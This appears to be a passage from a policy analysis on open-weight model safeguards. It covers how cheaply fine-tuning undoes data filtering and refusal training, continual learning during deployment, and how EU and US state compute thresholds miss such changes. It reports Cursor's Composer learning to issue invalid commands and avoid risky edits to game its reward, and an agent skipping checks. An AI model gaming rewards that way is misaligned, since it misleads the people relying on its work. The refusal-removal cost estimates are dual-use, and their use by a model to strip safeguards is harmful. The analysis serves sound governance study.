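| *Deep Ignorance* model | 6.9 billion | 8.6 GPU-hours, $33 | 15,800 GPU-hours, $60,000 | 1/1,830 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 50 GPU-hours, $190 | 4.75 million GPU-hours, $18 million | 1/95,000 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 506 GPU-hours, $1,900 | 26 million GPU-hours, $100 million | 1/52,000 |

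The formula agrees well with the experiment on the smallest model, for which Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run took close to 10 GPU-hours and would cost about $50. The 11 servers needed for ordinary fine-tuning of GLM-5 would finish the arithmetic in about 35 minutes.

Larger models might withstand training on more tokens. If GLM-5 withstood the same share of its pre-training tokens as the 6.9-billion-parameter model did, an attacker would need to train it on 15.5 billion tokens, which would cost about $9,800. Repeating Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals would cost only slightly less at the same rental price.

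Filtering alone also offers limited protection, because an attacker could later train the model on the removed documents. If those documents were of average length, the strong filter removed about 47 billion tokens. Training on all of them would take about a twelfth of the pre-training compute and should restore roughly what the filter prevented the model from learning. Many of the documents were harmless, so a selective attacker would need far fewer.

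The documents may be a bigger obstacle than the compute. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests, thousands of times the cost of the GPU time in their experiment. They expect that assembling a truly dangerous collection would require more expertise. This would hold back an amateur much more than a government laboratory that already has the documents and experts.

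### Follow-ups in 2026

The team published its models and, on its page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, invites others to look for situations in which filtering protects less. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing text itself explains the measured resistance, because in some of their runs the filtered model learned the material about as well as the unfiltered one. Those runs lasted only 293 updates, so they do not show what would happen over 10,000.

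Removing a whole document from the training data because it contains a few hazardous sentences wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30.

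The factor of 7,000 describes the filtered model before fine-tuning, and recovery takes much less than 7,000 times the effort. Fine-tuning the filtered model to the unfiltered level took 13 times as many tokens as reaching that level after unlearning.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the correct next token less likely. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model on medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. General ability hardly changed. But this model was trained on only about 20 billion tokens, and a single data-centre GPU could do the arithmetic for 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning in about half a minute.

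Maiwald and colleagues, whose team included AISI staff, tested data filtering on models that read protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing data. Performance on viral proteins returned at every model size, and the fine-tuning cost less than $80 of GPU time even for the largest model.

| Study | Protection | Tokens needed to restore performance | Share of pre-training |
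|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | filtering | up to 305 million | 1/1,800 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | filtering | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 1/400 to 1/240 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters | filtering | 0.10 million | 1/200,000 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters | filtering and suppression | 2.09 million | 1/9,900 |

The rows use different measures of recovery (answering biology questions, predicting medical text and predicting protein sequences), so they cannot be used to rank the methods. But in every row, restoring the lost performance took less than half a per cent of the pre-training compute.

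It is also unclear whether larger models resist change as well as smaller ones. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pre-training to recover, while Rathi and Radford found the opposite for language models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the largest model needed about five times as many tokens as the smallest to recover after suppression. It was pre-trained on nine times as much text, so the share was smaller, although they also used gentler suppression on it.

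*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. The larger models resisted fine-tuning better, but the fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens per subject at every model size. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited attacker and expect that more data or compute would recover some of what was filtered out.

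None of these 2026 studies trained a model as large as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, let alone GLM-5. The nearest evidence at larger scale is indirect but discouraging, because OpenAI's cuts to the biology data for gpt-oss-120b seem to have made little difference. A filter may also achieve little if it misses much of the material. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, the filtered model did as well on the excluded subjects as an unfiltered one trained with 85 per cent of the compute.

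### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best when a skill depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much hazardous biology is like this, and a model that has never read about a particular organism cannot easily infer its properties from general knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this in their protein models. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance on the other families changed little, so the models had relied on data about each family.

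Hacking depends much more on general skills. Someone looking for a flaw in a browser has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might fail, write a test and correct mistakes. Ordinary programming text teaches all of this. A developer could filter published attacks and security manuals out of the pre-training data, but a good programming model could still learn to hack through practice in post-training, as GLM-5.3 did.

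*Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how an independent team of seven people added cyber skills to existing open-weight models. The training material included 27,502 programming exercises as well as security tasks. Filtering out enough programming text to prevent this would leave a model of little use to programmers.

Roland and colleagues filtered out cybersecurity research papers, and their models became worse at predicting such papers. This does not show that the models would be worse at breaking into a computer. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

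Filtering out biology data can also make a model less useful to vaccine researchers, who need some of the same knowledge as someone making a weapon. Roland and colleagues' own method could reduce this problem. They added small sections to a model and trained each one mainly on a single hazardous subject. A developer could delete a section before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users. In their tests, the model without a section resisted fine-tuning on that subject about as well as a filtered model, and the method required only one pre-training run.

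## Models that keep learning while they are used

Filtering and fine-tuning change a model's weights before anyone uses the result. Some models now also change during use. If that becomes common, a copy on one machine could gain skills its developer never trained into it, and the updates to a large service could together amount to an undeclared training run.

### What counts as continual learning

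Here, continual learning means a lasting change in a model's weights or stored knowledge caused by what it processes while in use. Researchers often use the term more broadly. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) applies it to further rounds of pre-training and fine-tuning by the developer. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines it as increasing competence, by any means, as the world changes. The narrower definition is more useful for this section because it separates learning during use from ordinary training.

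| Activity | Changes the weights? | Lasts after the task? | Continual learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a long context | no | no | no |
| Keeping notes in an outside memory | no | yes | yes, but without training |
| Updating the weights from use | yes | yes | yes |
| Periodic retraining by the developer | yes | yes | no, it is a separate stage |
| Fine-tuning by a user | yes | yes | no, the user picks the data beforehand |

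A model can follow a manual placed in its context, but the next conversation starts without the manual. If an agent saves what it learned to a file and reads the file before each new task, its behaviour changes permanently even though its weights stay the same.

Retraining differs from continual learning mostly in timing. A developer who trains a model on a year of customers' conversations and then releases a new version is retraining it. If the developer releases a new version every few hours, each trained on conversations with the previous one, the service as a whole is learning continually.

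### Four ways to learn from use

The most direct method is to train the model on its input as it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, did this with models of 3 billion parameters. The model reads about 1,000 tokens, predicting each one before seeing it, and then takes a training step:

New weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

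The gradient describes how the prediction error would change if each weight increased slightly, so subtracting a small multiple of it reduces the error. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights. By the end of a text of 128,000 tokens, it has changed its weights about 128 times. Because the weights then contain a compressed version of the text, the model only has to look back directly at the last 8,000 tokens. This made it 2.7 times as fast on a text of 128,000 tokens as a model that looks back at everything.

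Normal pre-training optimizes a model's weights to work well without further changes, so it does not prepare the model to learn during use. Tandon and colleagues instead trained starting weights to work well after the model updates them as it reads a text. The model returns to those starting weights for each new text, so what it learned from the last one is lost unless someone saves the updated weights.

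Raw text is often poor training material. When Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a short passage, its accuracy on questions about the passage rose only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. Their method, SEAL, has the model write better material for itself:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
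2. Software fine-tunes a copy of the model on these statements.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that produced the best copies, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

After two rounds of this, accuracy reached 47.0 per cent, slightly better than with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But testing one list took 30 to 45 seconds, because it meant training and examining a whole model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage would take four to six hours if the tests ran one after another. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for step 3, and everyday use rarely provides those. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle write any program to change itself, but that SEAL and the paper's own method let the model produce only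 training data and training settings.

A third approach is to build the model with memories that update at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, attention handles the current text and the other layers hold what the model learned in pre-training. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a design from Google Research that adds a range of memories between these two. For example, one block of weights might change every thousand tokens, another every million, and a third almost never. New information would affect the fast block first, while the slow blocks would preserve older knowledge.

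Google built a proof-of-concept model called Hope, which predicted text better than a standard transformer and found details in long documents better than several rival designs. The full paper, *Nested Learning* (2025), also discusses how to turn an already trained model into a continual learner. This work is weak evidence that a model could learn a job over several months.

### Reinforcement learning from live use

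The fourth method is already in commercial use at Cursor, which makes a programming editor. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on users' reactions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

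0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when the probability p that the user accepts it is above 25 per cent, so the model learns to make no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so the company has to move quickly. In September 2025 it needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often.

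Cursor has since done the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. In a trial with users, the number of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

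Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A fast update cycle can spread a bad behavior to every user within hours, but it can also deliver the correction just as quickly.

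Cursor seems to be an exception, since Jain wrote that most other providers released a new model only every few months. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that telling a typical model it did well in a chat does not change its weights.

### Why models forget

The main obstacle to continual learning is that a network tends to lose old skills as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Each weight contributes to many skills, so a training step that reduces the model's error on biology text can make it worse at arithmetic. Pre-training largely avoids the problem by mixing all subjects, but a model that learns during use is trained on them in whatever order its users bring them up.

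In SEAL, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as the model learned new ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, which had to learn to use software tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. Only one method, SDFT, left the model at or above its original score on all three tasks. SDFT trains the model on new material while pulling it towards the answers its previous version would have given.

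The same method, SDFT, did badly when facts changed. In a test based on monthly copies of Wikipedia, its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. No method did best on every test. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did better than SDFT when facts changed but got worse at predicting share prices, where the rewards were mostly noise.

A model can also lose what it has learned when its weights stay fixed. GEPA, one of the eight methods, rewrites only the model's instructions. With it, the model improved quickly on the financial questions but lost almost all of that gain after the biology stage, because the new instructions no longer suited the financial questions.

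Developers can reduce forgetting by protecting part of the network or by mixing old examples into the new training data. Tandon and colleagues protected part of the network by updating only the last quarter of its blocks and giving each of those blocks a second set of weights that stayed fixed. The owner of a single copy can more simply save the old file and go back to it when necessary. An attacker who wants only one skill may not mind losing others, but hacking depends on many general skills, so heavy forgetting would probably hurt it too.

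A model can also lose its safeguards as it learns. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one method of suppressing hazardous knowledge, and a model that learns from harmless work might lose such protection in the same way. People are usually dissatisfied when a model refuses their request, so learning from users' reactions could gradually train refusals away unless the developer corrects for this.

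### How much today's systems learn

Sceptics doubt that any of this matters much yet, since most models' weights stay fixed between releases and agents can adapt by keeping records instead. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model could learn from each task only after they had scored it, so any improvement came from earlier tasks in the same setting.

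| What the agent carried forward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight updates from self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weight updates from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Records of its past attempts | 49.4% |
| Records and reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

The last two rows show results for the best of several ways of choosing which records to keep. Records alone helped much more than weight updates alone, and adding reinforcement learning to the best records gained only about two points.

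With records of past attempts, the agent no longer had to look up how the apps worked, but it also began to skip checks. On the database tasks, it submitted an answer without running any test queries more and more often. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, with weight updating ahead of giving the model records to read. An 8-billion-parameter model had to follow its operator's rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, adapting as the first model improved. After 100 scenarios, the best form of weight updating had raised the success rate from 27.2 to 75.2 per cent. When the model was given past examples to read instead, the rate was 24.1 per cent. One explanation is that records work well for stable facts, such as the layout of a database, but badly against an opponent that keeps changing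 tactics. Both studies used small models, so the ranking may differ for larger ones.

Researchers at the leading companies disagree about how hard continual learning is to achieve. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers the lack of it a major bottleneck. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026.

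In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a long context is not a substitute for weight updates. Some optimists think it may be, because a new employee may need six months to become productive, and a model with a long enough context could hold all six months of experience. Patel replies that these records would keep growing with every user, whereas training compresses experience and helps a model apply it to new cases. He also argues that companies waste what their models could learn in use, because 30 to 50 per cent of a lab's compute goes to inference that does nothing to improve the model.

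The sceptics are right about most current products. Cursor's published gains for Composer are a few per cent, and neither Mirtaheri and colleagues nor Fallah and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a severe-risk skill through use. But the 48-point gain in *CLaaS* required only two data-centre GPUs, one to run the model and one to train it, so cost does not explain why weight updates are rare.

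### When a fleet's learning adds up to a training run

Learning from a token takes 6 × N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters. This is three times as many as processing the token without learning from it. A model with 40 billion active parameters therefore needs 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP to learn from one token. At 50 tokens per second, day and night, one copy learns from about 1.6 billion tokens in a year, which takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

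| Copies learning for a year | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 billion | 4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 18,000 | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as GLM-5's pre-training |
| 26,000 | 42 trillion | 10^25 FLOP |
| 260,000 | 420 trillion | 10^26 FLOP |

Some laws use the last two amounts as thresholds. A fleet of 26,000 copies would process about 114 billion tokens a day, roughly as much as OpenAI was generating in early 2024, so a service of that size is realistic.

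The hardware would also be modest for a large company. An eight-GPU server can at best run 256 copies of GLM-5 at about 50 tokens per second each, so 26,000 copies need about 100 servers. At the useful speed assumed earlier, learning from all their tokens would take about 100 more servers. The company could spread these servers over many sites and add the learning to a service it already runs, so there would be no new cluster to notice.

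The copies' experience adds up only if the company merges their lessons into one model. Otherwise it has 26,000 slightly different models, each with one year of experience. The company can merge the lessons by sending the records to a central cluster and training one model on them, as Cursor does. Or each copy can calculate its own weight changes and share them, much as the machines in *Covenant-72B* did.

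The number of copies needed also depends on how the model learns and what counts as training. Reinforcement learning takes 8 × N FLOP per token if the total includes generating the text, so about 20,000 copies would reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, takes about 4 × N FLOP per token, so it would take 40,000 copies. If the model learns from only one token in ten, ten times as many copies are needed.

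Cursor does not publish enough information to calculate the total compute used for Composer's updates. If each cycle trained on 5 billion tokens and the model had 40 billion active parameters, a year of updates at nearly five cycles a day would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of 10^25.

A fleet that passes 10^25 FLOP this way may have learned less than a model pre-trained with that compute. Customers repeatedly ask for similar things, and Cursor describes their reactions as a noisy signal that needs large batches. But users also bring real problems that a developer could not easily invent, and a fleet used mainly by security professionals would get a lot of practice at finding flaws.

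### What one machine could learn

At 50 tokens per second, a single copy would need about 26,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but its weights could change in important ways much sooner. It would take less than five days to process the 20 million tokens used in the small fine-tuning example earlier. In about ten weeks it could learn from 305 million tokens, the number O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore filtered biology knowledge. The tokens would have to come from relevant documents, since ordinary office work would not teach the model virology.

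The owner would have enough computing power, since learning from 50 tokens per second takes less than half a per cent of the eight-GPU server's useful speed. With LoRA, the server also has enough memory to train a model of GLM-5's size, and it could alternate between using the model and updating it.

A model that learns while it is used is limited by a shortage of useful experience. The hacking course imagined earlier, with 1,000 exercises and many attempts at each, took 48 billion tokens. One copy generating 50 tokens per second would need 30 years to finish it. The owner could finish in about two months by running many attempts at once, but that would be a deliberate training run. A copy that learns only from its normal work will gain skills slowly, and mostly the skills that work requires. If the work is breaking into networks, each success or failure gives it a clear signal to learn from.

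### When training ends and what an evaluation covers

Training a conventional model ends when the developer stops changing the weights, usually shortly before release, though another company may then train it further. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor made Composer 2.5 by training the published weights of Kimi 2.5 further on code and then with reinforcement learning. When a model learns from use, training continues after release for as long as the updates do.

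This makes it harder to know what a safety test covers. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in a deployed model is "loss of certification", not GPU time. Benchmark results, attempts to break the model's safeguards and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights. At one version every five hours, Composer could have about 1,750 versions a year. A simulated attack in which a model writes 100 million tokens would take at least 29 hours on the eight-GPU server, and by then the service could have been updated five times.

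Cursor tests every version, but it says it does so to catch drops in quality, which takes much less time than searching for dangerous skills. The evaluator could test a saved version and treat the result as valid until the model has changed too much, but that limit is hard to set. The amount of compute used for updates is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because Anthropic's team removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals with about 1/2,160 of the compute estimated for its pre-training. Repeating a few sensitive tests on every version would be more informative, though it could miss a skill that nobody thought to test.

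These difficulties take a different form in each of three cases:

- **A fleet that shares its updates** is in training by any reasonable definition. Its operator knows how many tokens the model learns from and can add up the compute, keep old versions and pause the updates during a long evaluation.
- **A lone offline copy** is also in training if its weights change, but its compute stays far below any threshold that could apply to a large developer. The original evaluation describes only the version the owner started with, and nobody else can see how the copy has changed.
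- **An agent that only writes notes** uses no training compute at all. Its weights remain exactly those that the evaluators tested, yet its performance may be very different.

In an experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, saved notes raised an agent's success rate on tasks involving apps from 57.7 to 78.2 per cent without any change to the weights. An evaluation that starts with an empty memory would miss that gain, so it should include the notes the agent will have in use. The notes are also easy to copy to any other agent that runs the same model. In this experiment they mostly contained knowledge of one particular setting, which would help an attacker much more in a network the agent had already explored than in an unfamiliar one.

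An evaluator can only test in advance what the offline copy might become. OpenAI ran a similar test before releasing gpt-oss, when it tried to make the model dangerous. A test for the offline copy would have to cover months of learning from material the evaluator can only guess at.

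## What rules on training clusters catch and what they miss

Once somebody has a private copy of a model, nobody else can see what they do with it or how they change it. Many proposals for governing AI therefore concentrate on the time when the model is still in its developer's data centre. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Creating a dangerous capability takes a large cluster, which a government can find and inspect.
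2. Once the model exists, copying it costs almost nothing.
3. The copies run on hardware that is too common for anyone to supervise.
4. Control therefore has to work before the weights exist or before they leave the developer, because it cannot work afterwards.

The argument explains why governments watch clusters, but it is also a reason not to watch clusters alone. A rule that applies only to training cannot control the resulting weights if inspectors approve the run, miss it, or have no authority in the country where it takes place.

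### How well the argument holds up

The first developer of a dangerous general-purpose model needs a large cluster. At the useful speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 GPUs for three months. But the compute needed falls every year, by a factor estimated at anywhere from under two to 60. Some specialised biology models, such as AlphaFold, never needed a cluster. Someone who starts from published weights that already have the dangerous skill does not need to create it.

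Copying a model is nearly free only after its weights have been released or stolen. Anyone can download GLM-5, but copying a well-guarded closed model requires breaking in to steal the weights, and good security can raise the cost of that to millions of dollars. Training another model on a closed model's answers is cheaper, but it transfers only part of the capability, and mostly to companies that already have a strong model of their own.

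Common hardware is enough for some attackers but not for others. A workstation can run GLM-5.3 slowly, and no one supervises workstation sales. An attacker who wants quick results has to rent a server from a company that knows its customer and can close the account. An attacker who wants 100,000 copies working at once needs a larger cluster than one that could pre-train GLM-5 in three months.

The conclusion doesn't distinguish between the period before training and the period before release. Before training, a government knows how much compute the developer plans to use but can only guess what the model will be able to do. Before release, the developer or an outside institute can test the finished model. The period before release mattered much more for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai attributes the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training. An inspector who had approved the pre-training run would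 have learned little about the danger.

Some measures still limit the harm after a model is released, though they do not give anyone control of it again. Software makers can fix the flaws that the model finds, and hosting companies can refuse to run it.

### How the EU counts training compute

Each law described here places duties on a developer when a model's training compute passes a threshold. None limits the size of a cluster or requires permission to train. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 came closest to a rule on clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order required cloud companies to report clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 chips as fast as the H800, about 46 times as many as the GLM-5 run needed. President Trump revoked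 the order in January 2025.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the European market, must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, which it may learn before training starts.

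A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider can rebut this by proving that the model is not among the most advanced, but cannot cite its own safety measures as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

The Act does not explain the counting in detail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. As a general rule, a provider counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities:

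| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the weights, including fine-tuning | Experiments that only teach the staff something |
| Writing synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Writing synthetic data that is public |
| Training of any existing weights built into the model | Training of a stronger model whose outputs the new model learns from |
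| | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| | Training of separate models that score attempts in reinforcement learning |

The estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent. For models that use all their weights for every token, the guidelines suggest the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This formula would overestimate the compute for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. For GLM-5, using total parameters would give 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, above every threshold discussed here, while using only the active parameters gives 6.84 × 10^24 FLOP.

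If GLM-5.3's base took as much pre-training compute as GLM-5, and attention added the estimated quarter, the count starts at about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would pass the EU threshold if post-training and private synthetic data together took more than about a fifth of the compute that the formula gives for pre-training. Z.ai says that it greatly expanded post-training, so the model could be on either side of the threshold, and the permitted error is larger than the gap between the starting count and the threshold.

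Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The guidelines suggest counting a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the person modifying the model doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

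Everything a provider itself does to a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, counts as work on the same model and adds to its total compute. The provider has to track that total throughout the model's life. This seems to cover a service that keeps learning from its users, which could pass 10^25 FLOP long after release. But this is uncertain, because the Act's explanation of cumulative compute refers to work done "prior to deployment".

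### How three American states count it

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. California's SB 53, the first of the three laws, counts operations from the original training run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

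A developer above the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, and it must report critical safety incidents. Only a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $263 million, so a well-funded start-up with revenue below $500 million could train such a model and have only the first two duties.

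The first version of New York's RAISE Act went further, also covering models made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), that version applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on the compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The legislature then replaced the whole article. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and does not mention distillation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

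Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also counts compute from both the original run and later modifications. The engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the enacted law kept the 10^26 compute and $500 million revenue thresholds and also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

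Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is almost certainly not covered by any of the three laws. It could have reached 10^26 FLOP only if its post-training and synthetic data took more than 13 times as much compute as its pre-training. Yet CAISI estimated that its hacking ability was only about four months behind that of the leading American systems.

California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be needed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by excluding models below the compute threshold.

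### Four cases

The table shows how these laws apply to four ways of obtaining a dangerous model, assuming the model is available in Europe and the three states.

| Case | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a new model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | covered, with notice before training ends | covered |
| An outsider removes the refusals from published weights | no duties for the outsider | no duties for the outsider |
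| A competitor trains a small model on a frontier model's answers | covered only if the Commission designates it | not covered |
| A user gives an existing model 10,000 times the usual inference compute | no change | no change |

The laws are meant for new frontier training runs, and they work well for them. A developer planning to use 32,000 GPUs for three months knows long in advance that it will exceed the compute threshold. The laws then mostly require disclosure. California's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying, so a developer has to publish its report by the time it publishes the weights, but the law does not forbid the release.

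Making the fine-tuned copy takes far less compute than any of the thresholds. The European Commission expects a modification to change a model's risks significantly once it uses a third of the original compute, but removing refusals changes them with a tiny fraction of that. Anthropic's team weakened GLM-5.3's refusals with 2,200 GPU-hours. A third of GLM-5's pre-training compute is about 1.6 million GPU-hours, or 720 times as much. Renting that would cost $6 million, six times the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning falls outside the duties. This is deliberate, because thousands of small companies adapt models for harmless purposes.

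The state laws have a less obvious gap, because California and New York define a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, but on a plain reading neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer, so nobody has to report on it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. That would have narrowed the gap for large modifications, but 3 × 10^25 operations is more than 9,000 times the compute needed to weaken GLM-5.3's refusals.

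Distillation hides compute more effectively. Suppose a competitor trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A frontier model with 400 billion active parameters generates one trillion of those tokens, which takes another 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the competitor counts both amounts, for a total of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold. It does not count the compute used to train the frontier model, which might be a hundred times as much.

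The result may be different if the frontier model's own developer does the distilling. The guidelines mention distillation as one reason a model's boundaries are hard to draw, and they treat a provider's later development as part of the same model. A company that distills its own covered model may therefore keep its duties, while a competitor that trains on the same model's answers starts its compute count from zero.

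All four laws count only training compute, so they miss extra inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, enough extra inference could make a model below a threshold perform like one above it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord explains that lawmakers cannot simply add inference to the total, because the amount depends on how a user runs the model each time. The same model could then be above the threshold in one use and below it in another.

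### The case for keeping thresholds

The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives the fullest defence of training compute thresholds. It argues that no other measure combines all the useful properties of training compute. Training compute corresponds roughly to what a model can do, and developers cannot train a model without it. Developers can estimate its quantity before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Because the amounts are so large, a threshold spares universities, small companies and individual researchers.

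Estimating compute in advance is especially important if regulators need to act early. A capability test needs a finished model, and by then an insider or hacker could already have copied the weights. A regulator who wants to ask about security before the weights exist has little information except the size of the planned run.

Pistillo and colleagues propose the compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a procedure for updating it. They do not claim that compute measures danger. Lennart Heim, one of the paper's authors, and Leonie Koessler have similarly argued that a threshold separates the few models that deserve a closer look from the great majority that do not. The filter takes little effort to apply because a developer multiplies numbers it already has, and a regulator does not need to test thousands of models to find the few that matter.

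These laws can also delay the spread of a capability. If the first developer reports it and protects the weights, everyone else has to wait until they can create it themselves. Defenders can use that time, as the organisations in Project Glasswing did with Mythos Preview. However, that head start came from Anthropic's decision to restrict access, which none of these laws would have required.

This is a convincing argument for having some threshold, but a weaker one for setting it high. Flagging a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork for its developer, which is less serious than letting a dangerous model go without the closer review that flagging would trigger.

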